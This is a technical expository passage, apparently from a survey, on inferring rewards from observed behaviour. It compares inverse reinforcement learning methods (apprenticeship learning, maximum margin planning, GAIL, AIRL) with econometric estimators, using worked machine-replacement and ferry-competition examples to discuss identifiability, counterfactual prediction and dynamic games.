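1. Find the weights, with squares summing to at most one, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
2. Stop if t is below a chosen tolerance ε.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.

Suppose the program observes the manager who keeps new machines and replaces old ones. The manager always starts with a new machine, and the program's list includes "never replace".

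| Round | Proposed costs | Margin | Best policy for those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | μ = 0.95, R = −0.33 | 14.53 | Always replace |
| 2 | μ = 0.47, R = 0.88 | 2.21 | Keep new, replace old |
| 3 | None | 0 | – |

The first proposal implies, absurdly, that the manager earns money by replacing machines, but its best policy, "always replace", is the alternative the observer needs to get a lower limit on R. In the second round, the best policy is the manager's own. Once that policy is on the list, no weights can make her better than every listed policy, so the algorithm stops.

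Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops. Their bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features and with the inverse square of the tolerance. They also derived a formula for how many recorded trajectories are enough. With 15 features, about 19,000 trajectories are enough to be 95 percent sure of coming within 10 percent of the largest possible value. Far fewer can be enough in practice. In a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, the program came close to the expert's performance with a few trajectories, while copying the expert's action in each recorded square took many more.

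"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes an experiment in which a simulated car learned five driving styles, each from two minutes of demonstration. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and then a person picked one of the policies it had produced. The results resembled the demonstrations but didn't match them. For a "nasty" style that involved hitting other cars, the demonstrator spent 47 percent of the time in the right lane, while the learned policy spent 58 percent.

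### Margins that grow with the difference

In *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich wanted robots to plan routes across open country. Engineers could easily say which route a robot should take, but had to tune the cost of each type of terrain by hand until the robot chose that route. Ratliff and colleagues instead learned the costs from example routes.

Their method demands a larger margin from alternatives that differ more from the example. For instance, the required margin ℓ(π′) can be the number of squares on the map that the alternative visits and the teacher didn't. A candidate w then has the shortfall

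$$\max_{\pi'} \big[w\cdot f(\pi') + \ell(\pi')\big] - w\cdot f(\pi_{obs}).$$

The program minimises the average of this shortfall, or of its square, over the examples, plus a penalty on large weights. In each round it finds the best route under the current weights, with a bonus for differing from the teacher's route. Any fast route planner can do this step. The program then changes the weights to make the teacher's route more attractive and the planner's route less attractive. After seeing one example that kept to the road, it planned routes along roads in another part of the map, and after an example that avoided roads, it chose more hidden routes.

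Rawat and Rust note that Ratliff and colleagues' method resembles Bajari and colleagues' estimator. Both penalise reward functions under which an alternative earns a higher reward than the observed behaviour, but Ratliff and colleagues' method counts only the largest violation for each example and also requires the observed behaviour to beat the alternatives by a margin.

That margin can bias the estimate. The shopkeeper from earlier has payoff −a² + 2θaε, with a true θ of 1 and shocks with mean zero and variance one. Suppose the alternatives multiply his orders by 1 + t and the required margin is 0.1|t|. The shortfall is then smallest at the true value, θ = 1. If the observer requires this margin only from alternatives that increase the response to temperature, the minimum moves to 0.975. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues objected more broadly in 2010 that margin methods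 treat the demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives, although real demonstrations are noisy, sometimes poor, and influenced by factors the features omit. This was one motivation for maximum-entropy IRL, which treats choices as probabilistic.

### What a computed alternative can detect

Adding constants to the shopkeeper's orders could not rule out any θ, but comparing the orders with the best policy for each candidate θ rules out every wrong value. Under a candidate θ, the best policy beats the observed orders by (θ − 1)², which is zero only at the true value, θ = 1. For θ = 1.5, for example, the best policy is to order 1.5ε, which beats the observed orders by 0.25. An observer who computes the best policy therefore can't miss an error by changing the orders in the wrong direction, because the best policy changes whatever part of the behaviour the candidate gets wrong.

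Each computed policy also rules out other candidates. The orders 1.5ε do better than the observed ones under every θ above 1.25, so they rule out all of those values. If the program next tries θ = 1.25, the new policy rules out everything above 1.125. The error halves each time, and after ten rounds the upper limit is about 1.0005. The shortfall from the best policy is also much less flat near the true θ than the criterion for random multipliers, because it is proportional to the square of the error rather than its fifth power.

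### From a loop to a game

In 2007, Syed and Schapire treated apprenticeship learning as a game. One player picks a policy and the other picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w}\; w\cdot\big[f(\pi)-f(\pi_{obs})\big].$$

They assumed that the observer knows whether each feature is good or bad, so that no weight is negative. The learned policy can then be better than the expert's. If the expert drives both more slowly and less safely than necessary, a faster and safer policy is better whatever the weights are.

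Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's loop in similar terms. The weights act as a classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the program's, and the planner looks for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert's. Ho and Ermon made the classifier explicit in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), usually shortened to GAIL. A neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D(s,a) that a given state and action came from the expert. Rawat and Rust write the problem as

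$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; E_{obs}[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where the expectations weight each state and action by how often, after discounting, the policy reaches it, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. The program alternates between training D to tell the two sources apart and training π to make that harder. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{d_{obs}(s,a)}{d_{obs}(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)},$$

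where d is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s.

If training succeeds perfectly, the two frequencies are equal and D is one half wherever the expert goes, so a reward based on D is constant over everything the expert does. In the machine example, D would not explain why the manager never replaces a new machine, because neither she nor the program ever does so and the formula gives 0/0. Rawat and Rust report that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) found a similar gap in GAIL and related methods, which do not determine action values for states and actions missing from the expert's data.

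In 2018, Fu and colleagues tried to recover a usable reward with adversarial IRL (AIRL). They built the discriminator from g(s,a) + βh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h absorbs potential-based shaping. They proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and both the reward and g depend only on the state. If the reward also depends on the action, as the machine's does, changes in h can offset changes in g.

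Economists usually have to deal with rewards that depend on the action, and recent work uses their solution. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) applied AIRL to readers of serialised fiction, with the text of each chapter as part of the state. They assumed that a reader who stops gets a payoff of zero from then on. This fixes h, which makes it possible to work out the payoff from reading on. Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2023) studied adversarial estimation in economics more generally, using a discriminator that separates real from simulated data. In large samples, this method is equivalent to matching averages of the data with the most efficient weights, so training the discriminator also selects the informative comparisons.

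### What the computation costs

These algorithms have to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did this in each of its 30 rounds, whereas the two-step estimator can reuse its simulations. Rawat and Rust estimate that the number of operations in one step of policy iteration is roughly the cube of the number of states. For the simulated car industry, which has 62,016 states, that is about 240 trillion operations, unless most transitions are impossible and the program can skip them.

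Several methods reduce this computation. Guided cost learning (2016) improves the policy by only a few steps before it updates the reward. Oğuz and Bray (2026) rewrote the estimation problem so that the program doesn't have to solve the agent's problem for each candidate reward. They report speedups of up to a thousandfold, including for rewards that are neural networks.

Planning also requires a model of the environment. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the transition probabilities were known. GAIL doesn't need a model, but it has to try out its policies in the environment and observe the results, and the bus company would not have allowed that with Zurcher's buses.

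An imperfect plan weakens the test but can't rule out the true reward if the observer values the plan correctly, because any policy that the agent could have followed gives a valid inequality. For example, if the planner can fall short of the best policy by 0.01, it might return the shopkeeper's observed orders at θ = 1.1, and the observer would have no reason to reject that value. A poor plan can do more damage in maximum-margin planning, because the program adjusts the weights in response to the plan and may move them in the wrong direction.

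Errors in valuing the policies are more dangerous, because a planner tends to select policies whose value is overestimated. Suppose 100 alternatives are exactly as good as the observed policy, and simulation adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of $1,000 to their estimated values. The one with the highest estimate will appear about $2,500 better than the observed policy, and the observer may reject the true reward. Valuing the selected policy again with fresh random draws removes this bias, but it doesn't help if the transition probabilities are wrong, because the new draws use the same probabilities.

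An observer can also combine the two approaches by computing the best policy for each of a few plausible but different values of θ and adding these policies to the two-step estimator's list of alternatives. This requires solving a handful of planning problems and makes it less likely that all the alternatives fail to constrain the same parameter.

### Why a good imitation doesn't confirm the reward

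In the machine example, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stopped with R = 1.9μ. It would have stopped there whether the true R was 1.1μ or 2.8μ, because the manager behaves the same way in both cases. Abbeel and Ng state that their method need not recover the true reward.

Their performance guarantee explains why. If the program's feature totals are within ε of the expert's, then for all weights whose squares sum to at most one,

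$$|w\cdot f(\pi) - w\cdot f(\pi_{obs})| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The program therefore does about as well as the expert, whatever the expert wanted, provided the features capture it. But a close match is then equally consistent with every choice of weights, so it can't be evidence for the ones the program used.

In one driving style from the driving experiment, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The learned weights gave collisions a slightly positive reward, 0.009, although the demonstrator was meant to be indifferent to them. The program still drove in the middle lane all the time and hit cars at almost the same rate as the demonstrator.

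Matching the feature totals doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Suppose the only features are the shares of time in each lane, and an expert spends half of every trip in the left lane and half in the right. A program that tosses a coin before each trip and stays in one lane has the same averages. Abbeel and Ng's method can produce such mixtures, because one version of its output picks a policy from the list at random at the start of each trip.

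### How the traditions compare

Rawat and Rust's survey compares the assumptions and methods of the two fields but has no experiments of its own. The table therefore compares what each approach is designed to do, not how well it performs on the same data.

| Approach | Source of alternatives | Treatment of shocks | Output | Guarantee | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step inequalities | The analyst's list, often random changes | Private shocks with an assumed distribution | Parameters, or a set of them | Converges on the truth if the list identifies it | Predicting the effects of new policies |
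| Moment inequalities | Feasible changes to recorded choices | Mostly unspecified, with limits on averages | Usually a range | Confidence set covers the truth in large samples | Measuring costs under weak assumptions |
| Logit and maximum-entropy models | No list; choice probabilities compare all actions | Gumbel shocks or an entropy bonus | A reward, given an anchor or a formula | Converges if the model is right and identified | Prediction in economics, imitation in computer science |
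| Ng and Russell's linear programme | All one-step deviations | None | One reward from the cone | Observed policy is optimal under it | Explaining or reproducing behaviour |
| Apprenticeship learning | Best policy for each proposed reward | None | A policy or a mixture of policies | Performs nearly as well as the expert | Imitation |
| Maximum-margin planning | Best plan for each proposed reward, with a bonus for straying | Slack for imperfect examples | Costs for a planner | Average error shrinks over repeated tasks if some weights meet every margin | Robot navigation |
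| Adversarial imitation | The program's current policy | Entropy bonus | A policy and a discriminator | Matches the expert's visits if training fully succeeds | Imitation in large problems |

Some recent estimators fall between these rows. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) keep the economists' two steps but use a reinforcement-learning method to estimate future values directly from recorded transitions, without modelling the transition probabilities. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain estimate the reward with neural networks and fix its level as economists do, by assuming that the payoff of one action is known.

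## Observing and predicting behaviour in changed environments

Rewards that fit the manager's behaviour equally well may imply different behaviour in other circumstances. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that people change their decision rules when their circumstances change, so a rule estimated under one government policy may fail under another. Cao and colleagues cite this warning as a reason to look for the specific reward an agent faces instead of any reward that fits the agent's behaviour.

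### How a shaped reward fails after a change

For the machine with two ages and no shocks, with μ = 1, R = 2.6 and β = 0.9, the manager keeps new machines and replaces old ones because R lies between 1 and 2.9. Shaping the reward with Φ(new) = 1 and Φ(old) = 0 adds 0.9 to an action's reward if it leads to a new machine and subtracts 1 if it starts from one.

| Reward | Keep new | Replace new | Keep old | Replace old |
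|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | −2.6 | −2 | −2.6 |
| Shaped | −2 | −2.7 | −2 | −1.7 |

Shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, so both rewards imply the policy that the observer sees.

Suppose the supplier's quality then falls, and a replacement works only half the time. When it fails, the manager has paid in full and has an old machine next period. Under the true reward, always keeping the machine is worth −2/0.1 = −20 from an old machine and −1 + 0.9(−20) = −19 from a new one. Replacing an old machine once is worth

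$$-2.6 + 0.9\left[\tfrac12(-19)+\tfrac12(-20)\right] = -20.15,$$

so she should now keep it. Under the shaped reward, always keeping is worth −20 from either age, and replacing an old machine once is worth −1.7 + 0.9(−20) = −19.7. An observer who used the shaped reward would wrongly predict that she goes on replacing old machines. If she took his advice and did so, she would lose about 1.03 in true value, starting from an old machine.

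The shaped reward includes a bonus of 0.9 for replacing, which was right when every replacement produced a new machine. Under the new transition probabilities, the bonus that leaves behaviour unchanged is 0.45. The extra 0.45 outweighs the 0.15 by which keeping is really better. In general, if the transition probabilities change from P to P̃, using the old shaped reward is like using a correctly shaped one and adding

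$$\beta\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'|s,a)-\tilde P(s'|s,a)\big]\Phi(s')$$

to the payoff of each action. This error is zero if Φ is constant.

Ng, Harada and Russell avoided the problem in 1999 by letting the bonus depend on the state the agent reaches, so that a failed replacement earns no bonus. But an observer who infers one number for each state and action has averaged over the old transition probabilities, so he can't tell how much of that number is such a bonus.

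### What the new behaviour adds

The same change becomes useful if the observer sees how the manager responds to it. Suppose she starts keeping old machines. A machine of either age will then be old next period, so a new one is worth exactly μ more than an old one. Replacing an old machine saves 2μ in maintenance and gives her half a chance of that extra μ next period, which is worth 0.45μ today. She prefers to keep the machine only if

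$$R \;\geq\; 2.45\mu.$$

This narrows the interval for R from [1, 2.9]μ to [2.45, 2.9]μ. If she had kept replacing old machines, the observer would have narrowed it to [1, 2.45]μ instead.

If replacement works with probability p, the dividing line is (2 + 0.9p)μ. An observer who could set p could therefore find any R between 2μ and 2.9μ as precisely as he liked. He could learn nothing more about an R below 2μ this way, because the manager in this model pays for either maintenance or a replacement, and would choose even a useless replacement if it cost less than maintaining an old machine.

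### When two environments are enough

With logit shocks, two environments can determine the whole reward up to a constant, even without a cost formula. Let subscripts 1 and 2 mark the environments. The reward is the same in both, so the two expressions for it must agree:

$$\log\pi_1(a|s)+V_1(s)-\beta_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'|s,a)V_1(s') = \log\pi_2(a|s)+V_2(s)-\beta_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'|s,a)V_2(s').$$

The observer knows everything except V₁ and V₂, so he has |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so at least one combination of the unknowns is always undetermined.

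For example, the manager with μ = 1.79 and R = 5.24 replaces 10 percent of new machines and 40 percent of old ones. When replacement works only half the time, these figures fall to about 6 and 28 percent. The log odds of replacing fall by 0.56 at both ages. Let e be the payoff from replacing a new machine minus the payoff from replacing an old one. The choice probabilities imply that a new machine is worth e + 1.39 more than an old one before the change and e + 1.53 more afterwards. The fall in the log odds must then satisfy

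$$0.9(e+1.39)-0.45(e+1.53) = 0.56,$$

which gives e = 0 up to rounding. The observer has found out that replacement costs the same at both ages, which the cost formula had simply assumed. The other payoffs follow, up to a constant.

The data also provide a partial check on whether the reward stayed the same. If the log odds had fallen by different amounts at the two ages, no single reward could explain both sets of choices. But the check can miss some changes in the reward. If the supplier had raised its price at the same time, the log odds would still have fallen equally at both ages, and the observer would have calculated the wrong e.

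Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations leave only the constant free. They prove that either no reward then fits both policies or the reward is determined up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. They place the matrices I − β₁P₁ₐ and I − β₂P₂ₐ side by side for each action a, then stack the resulting blocks. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. A similar condition covers three or more environments.

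Two agents in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other and the observer knows both discount factors. With two actions, the condition is that the difference between the actions' transition matrices has rank |S| − 1. The two-age machine meets this condition because keeping and replacing the machine lead to different ages. If both actions always led to the same next state, patience would not affect the choice, so observing the second agent would add no information.

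Rolland and colleagues checked the rank condition in 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and it held in every one. It also held in a grid of 100 squares when they changed either the randomness of movement or the discount factor. All their experts were simulated and followed the model exactly.

Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. With two discount factors, the formula for e divides by the difference between them, so factors of 0.9 and 0.5 multiply errors in the estimated log odds and values by 2.5, while 0.9 and 0.85 multiply them by 20. Rank is also very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. For estimated matrices, Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which requires the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix to exceed a limit that grows with the estimation error. Liu and Lin (2026), in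 *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, describe a similar problem for firms whose rivals behave almost identically in every market. In the simplest case they consider, a tenth as much variation in the rivals' behaviour requires about a hundred times as much data.

### What no number of environments can show

An observer can't identify some parts of a reward, however many environments they see. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an *exogenous* variable, one whose changes depend only on its own past value, such as the weather. Suppose the manager enjoys her job more in summer. She gets this extra payoff whatever she does about the machine, and she can't make summer come sooner, so it never affects her decisions, and observing her with a different supplier or in a different climate wouldn't reveal it.

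This matters for applications because economic models often include variables, such as demand or share prices, that no single firm controls. Rolland and colleagues simulated a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. With 400 states, the stacked matrix had rank 552, well short of the 799 needed. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the two environments determined the weights exactly.

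### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments can learn more about the reward than one who waits for a supplier to change. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies this case for agents without shocks whose reward depends only on the state. Multiplying such a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change behaviour in any environment, so the paper treats the results as different ways of writing the same reward. It separates this ambiguity from the kind that exists only because the observer has not yet run an experiment that would resolve it.

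If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely, a short series of experiments removes the second kind of ambiguity. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One experiment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state.

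Next, the observer lets the agent choose between staying in some other state forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best state, the other state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The observer finds the probability at which the agent is indifferent by repeatedly halving the range of possible probabilities, for all states at the same time. With 100 states, about 20 experiments are enough to estimate every reward to within 0.01.

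Because few observers have that much control, Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a limited list of environments. Their algorithm picks the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions still consistent with the data, whatever the agent does. They prove that it eliminates almost as much volume as the best possible plan and needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

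One experiment tested an algorithm that chooses which mazes to observe an agent in. The observer could build walls in a 10 by 10 maze where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The error was the largest difference between the estimated and true value of any square. The best method that used a single maze had an error above 5, more than half the value of the most valuable square. After 25 mazes, the algorithm had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. These results assume that the observer sees what the agent would do from every square. The algorithm also had to approximate its rule for choosing the next maze by comparing ten randomly drawn mazes each time.

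An agent with logit shocks would usually take fewer experiments, because its choice probabilities also show how strongly it prefers one option to another.

### Predictions that do not depend on the normalisation

An observer often has only one environment and can't run experiments, but he may still be able to predict what would happen if conditions changed. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that data can determine such a prediction without determining the reward. They give criteria for which predictions the data determine, including predictions about what happens when the available actions change. In their examples, about firms entering and leaving a market and farmers' use of land, the data determine some predictions but not others.

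The machine with logit shocks gives examples of both. The table compares the true costs with two common normalisations, which fit the original choices equally well. Each cell gives the predicted percentages of new and old machines that the manager would replace.

| Change | True costs | Replacing pays zero | Keeping pays zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 40 | 10, 40 | 10, 40 |
| Subsidy of 1 per replacement | 19, 59 | 19, 59 | 19, 59 |
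| Subsidy of half the replacement cost | 44, 82 | 10, 40 | 24, 43 |
| Replacement works half the time | 6, 28 | 6, 28 | 12, 44 |

The prediction for the fixed subsidy is the same under every normalisation. The subsidy adds the same known amount to each version of the reward, so the versions still differ only by shaping under the same transition probabilities. In every version, the subsidy is worth about 3.5 to a manager with a new machine, although the total value of her position before the subsidy is −29.3, 23.0 or 4.7, depending on the version.

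The proportional subsidy fails because its size depends on the level of the replacement cost. If the observer has set that cost to zero, a subsidy of half the cost is also zero, so he predicts no response.

When replacement becomes unreliable, setting the payoff of replacing to zero still introduces no error into the prediction. If the observer has instead set the payoff of keeping to zero, an old machine appears to be worth more than a new one, so the observer wrongly predicts that the manager will replace more machines as replacements become less reliable.

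Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for a prediction to carry over to a new environment. Every reward that fits the observed agents leads to optimal behaviour in the new environment if and only if watching an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a simulated grid with random, exogenous wind, observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward remained undetermined. In the investment model, observing two firms was enough to predict the behaviour of a third whose productivity was far more volatile.

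If the data don't determine a prediction, the observer can report bounds on it. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the tightest bounds that the data and assumptions allow. When the outcome is a single number, such as the average gain from a subsidy, the possible values form an interval.

### Ordering evidence by the ambiguity it leaves

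In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning to different kinds of evidence. For each kind, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. One source is at least as informative as another if every change that is undetectable from the first is also undetectable from the second. A source is good enough for a task if no change that is undetectable from it would affect the result.

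By this standard, logit choice probabilities from a single environment are more informative than a record of the best actions, because they determine the reward up to shaping, while the best actions only narrow it to a cone of rewards. In general, neither is enough to predict behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

Evidence about complete histories can narrow the set further. Shaping lowers the total reward of an endless history by the value of Φ at its starting state. If the manager could say how much better one history was than another that started with a machine of a different age, the observer could rule out any Φ that differs between the two ages. Comparing histories that start at the same age would not rule these out.

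The ordering is only partial, because two sources may each rule out rewards that the other can't. Which source is more useful then depends on the task.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Sometimes the observer has to choose one reward from the many that fit the observed behaviour. The usual selection rules, such as choosing the reward with the largest margin, don't guarantee the true one. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose that the observer consider how he will use the reward, and choose the one that limits his loss in that use if the least favourable reward in the feasible set turns out to be true.

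The machine without shocks shows how the choice depends on the task. Suppose μ = 1, the observer knows only that R is between 1 and 2.9, and he must recommend what to do with an old machine now that replacement works half the time. Replacing old machines is better than always keeping them by

$$\frac{2.45-R}{0.145}.$$

The manager loses 10 if he recommends keeping and R is 1, but only 3.1 if he recommends replacing and R is 2.9. Replacing is therefore the safer recommendation, and he will make it if he assumes any R below 2.45. If the true cost is 2.6, as before, replacing is still the wrong recommendation, but she loses only about 1.

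If he instead has to report how much better replacing is, the possible answers range from −3.1 to 10. Reporting the midpoint, about 3.4, which corresponds to R = 1.95, gives the smallest worst-case error. Assuming R = 1 would work just as well for the recommendation, but the reported figure could be off by 13.1.

These choices do not depend on how likely each R is. An observer with good reason to think replacements are expensive might sensibly recommend keeping old machines.

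### Carrying an estimated reward to a new environment

Even after fixing a normalisation, the observer has to estimate the reward from limited data, and errors in the estimate carry over to the new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, drivers may demonstrate their skill on a closed test track when the car will have to drive in a city. The observer has demonstrations from the first environment, but only records of how actions change the state in the second, and the actions in those records need not be good ones.

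Hao, van der Laan and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together. The more obvious method is to estimate the reward from the demonstrations and then plan in the second environment as if that reward were exact, but any error in the estimate then has a first-order effect on the plan. Their joint method is a minimax problem, in which the minimisation chooses values for states and actions and the maximisation finds where those values violate the equations. "Minimax" here does not mean guarding against the worst reward in the feasible set.

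Solving for both environments jointly adjusts the first environment's values for their effect on the second. Small errors in solving the first environment's equations then have no first-order effect on the result, but sampling error in the transitions of both environments remains. The joint method's guarantee also requires the demonstrations to cover the situations that good behaviour would lead to in the second environment, and demonstrations on a test track might not. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues report that experiments with a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with their theory.

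With unlimited data, both methods converge on the same answer, so neither can correct a normalisation that leads to the wrong prediction.

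## Inferring payoffs when several agents interact

A company's environment includes rivals that make their own choices. Suppose two ferry companies, A and B, decide each summer whether to serve an island. Each earns more if the other stays away, and a company that didn't run last summer has to pay to start up again. The state is therefore the set of companies that ran last summer. To infer A's payoffs, an observer has to account for what A expected B to do.

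### Each company's best policy, given the others

Most empirical work on competing firms assumes a *Markov perfect equilibrium*. Each company's policy depends only on the current state and its own private shock, and in every state it is the best policy available while the other companies keep theirs. For A this means

$$V_A(s;\pi_A,\pi_B,\theta_A) \;\geq\; V_A(s;\pi_A',\pi_B,\theta_A)$$

for every state s and every alternative policy π′_A. B has its own inequalities, with A's policy fixed.

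B's actions can change even when its policy is held fixed. If A skips a summer, B sees a different state the next year and may act differently under the same policy. A might gain more if it could publicly commit to running every summer, because B might then change its policy and stay away. Such a gain wouldn't contradict the equilibrium, so the observer can't use it to rule out a reward.

With B's policy fixed, A faces an ordinary single-agent problem, as Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain. If q(b|s) is the probability that B takes action b in state s, A's expected payoff from action a is

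$$\bar r_A(s,a) = \sum_b q(b|s)\, r_A(s,a,b).$$

The transition probabilities average over B's actions in the same way. Single-agent methods can then recover r̄_A, but the observer still has to work out how A's payoff depends on B's actions.

### When the data mix several equilibria

A game may have several equilibria, meaning pairs of policies that are best responses to each other. Aguirregabiria and colleagues list three conditions that together guarantee a single equilibrium: the game has a last period, the firms are alike, and only one firm can invest in each period. Dropping any one of these conditions can allow more than one equilibrium.

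The two-step estimator avoids searching for these equilibria, but it requires A's policy to be a best response to the policy estimated for B. This condition can fail if the observer pools records from different equilibria.

For example, suppose that starting up is free, so each summer can be treated separately, and that a company earns 3 if it runs alone and −3 if both run. With logit shocks, there is an equilibrium in which A runs in 93 percent of summers and B in 7 percent, another with the roles reversed, and a third in which each runs half the time. Suppose A is the dominant company on three quarters of the islands and B on the rest. In the pooled records, A runs 71 percent of the time and B 29 percent. But at the true payoffs, a company whose rival runs 29 percent of the time should run 78 percent of the time, so A's inequalities fail. If the observer knows that a company earns 3 by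 running alone, he will calculate from A's choices that competition costs a company 7.3, and from B's choices that it costs 5.5, when the true figure is 6.

If he can group the islands by equilibrium, he can use the differences between equilibria to estimate the cost. When B's probability of running rises from 0.07 to 0.93, the log odds that A runs fall from 2.58 to −2.58. Dividing the fall of 5.16 by the rise of 0.86 gives the correct cost of 6.

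Liu and Lin describe a similar problem when markets differ in ways the data don't record. Averaging the equilibria of different types of market does not generally produce an equilibrium of any one type. If there are more equations than unknowns, a test may reject the pooled model, but it can't show that the mix of market types is the reason.

### Why something must shift the rival alone

Even with a single equilibrium, choices in one state aren't enough to identify how competition affects A. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2009) show this in *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Analysis of a Dynamic Discrete Game* by counting equations and unknowns. If n firms have K + 1 actions each, one of which always has a payoff of zero, the choice probabilities in each state give nK equations. But there are nK(K + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ unknown payoffs, because each firm's payoff can differ for every combination of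 its rivals' actions. Two ferry companies with two actions each give two equations and four unknowns, while five give five equations and 80 unknowns.

They solve this with an *exclusion restriction*, which assumes that some part of the state affects the rivals' payoffs but not the firm's own, given the rivals' current actions. In the ferry example, whether B ran last summer can play this role. It affects B's decision, because B may have to pay to start up, but A's profit this summer depends only on whether B is running now. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2008) studied identification in a similar framework with discrete states.

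Suppose the companies are alike, β is 0.9 and the payoff from not running is zero. The first two columns of numbers in the table are the observed probabilities, and the last is A's expected payoff from running, r̄_A.

| Ran last summer | A runs | B runs | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | −1.26 |
| Only B | 20% | 90% | −2.35 |
| Only A | 90% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Both | 65% | 65% | −0.53 |

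The observer calculates the last column as he would for a single agent. Running this summer saves A the start-up cost next summer. The choice probabilities imply that this advantage will be worth 1.81 next summer if B stays away now, and 0.99 if B runs. When only A ran last summer, its log odds of running are 2.20. Subtracting the discounted advantage, 0.9(0.8 × 1.81 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 1.48, leaves an expected payoff today of 0.72.

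Now let u₁ be A's payoff from running alone and u₂ its payoff when both run, in summers when A doesn't have to start up. The last two rows of the table give

$$0.80\,u_1 + 0.20\,u_2 = 0.72, \qquad 0.35\,u_1 + 0.65\,u_2 = -0.53.$$

The solution is u₁ ≈ 1.3 and u₂ ≈ −1.5, so competition lowers A's payoff by about 2.8. The first two rows give payoffs of about 0.1 and −2.6 when A has to start up, so the start-up cost is about 1.2 without competition and 1.1 with it. The observer didn't assume these two costs would be close, so their agreement gives some support to a model with one start-up cost.

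Without the exclusion restriction, he couldn't rule out that competition has no effect. Payoffs of 0.72 and −0.53 that depend only on whether B ran last summer would explain A's choices just as well. The restriction can also be wrong. If some passengers hold B's tickets from last year, and this lowers A's payoff by 0.3 whether or not B is running now, the same choices would imply that competition lowers an established A's payoff by 2.1 instead of 2.8.

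In general, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the payoffs are identified if, for each value of a firm's own state, the excluded variables take at least (K + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ values that give linearly independent equations. For five ferry companies that means 16 values, exactly the number of possible histories of the four rivals. The proof also requires a known discount factor and logit shocks, although they say the logit assumption is easy to relax.

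Hidden conditions that last for years can undermine the restriction. If an island has a popular festival that the log doesn't record, B is more likely to have run there last summer, and A also earns more there now. The observer may then underestimate how much competition from B reduces A's earnings. Berry and Compiani (2019), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Dynamic Models*, propose using variables that affected earlier decisions but have no direct effect on current ones, such as the past size of a market. These variables must also be unrelated to the hidden conditions. Even then, the method may only narrow the policy down to a set of possible policies.

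### Payoffs in states that are never reached

Suppose A has never served the island because B would start a fare war if it did. The log contains no fare war, so the observer can't estimate how B would respond to A's entry, and therefore can't value the alternative in which A enters. His conclusion about A's costs depends heavily on that response. If B would fight, A's absence shows only that entry would not pay during a fare war, whereas if B would share the route, it shows that entry would not pay even then.

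The log also contains no choice by B between fighting and sharing. Under the equilibrium assumption, whatever B would do if A entered must be best for B, but the observer doesn't know which action that is. Even with logit shocks, which give A some chance of entering, A might never enter during the period a real log covers.

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues note that the definition of Markov perfect equilibrium excludes strategies such as tit for tat, in which a firm punishes past behaviour that has no effect on current payoffs. Real companies may use such strategies to keep prices high.

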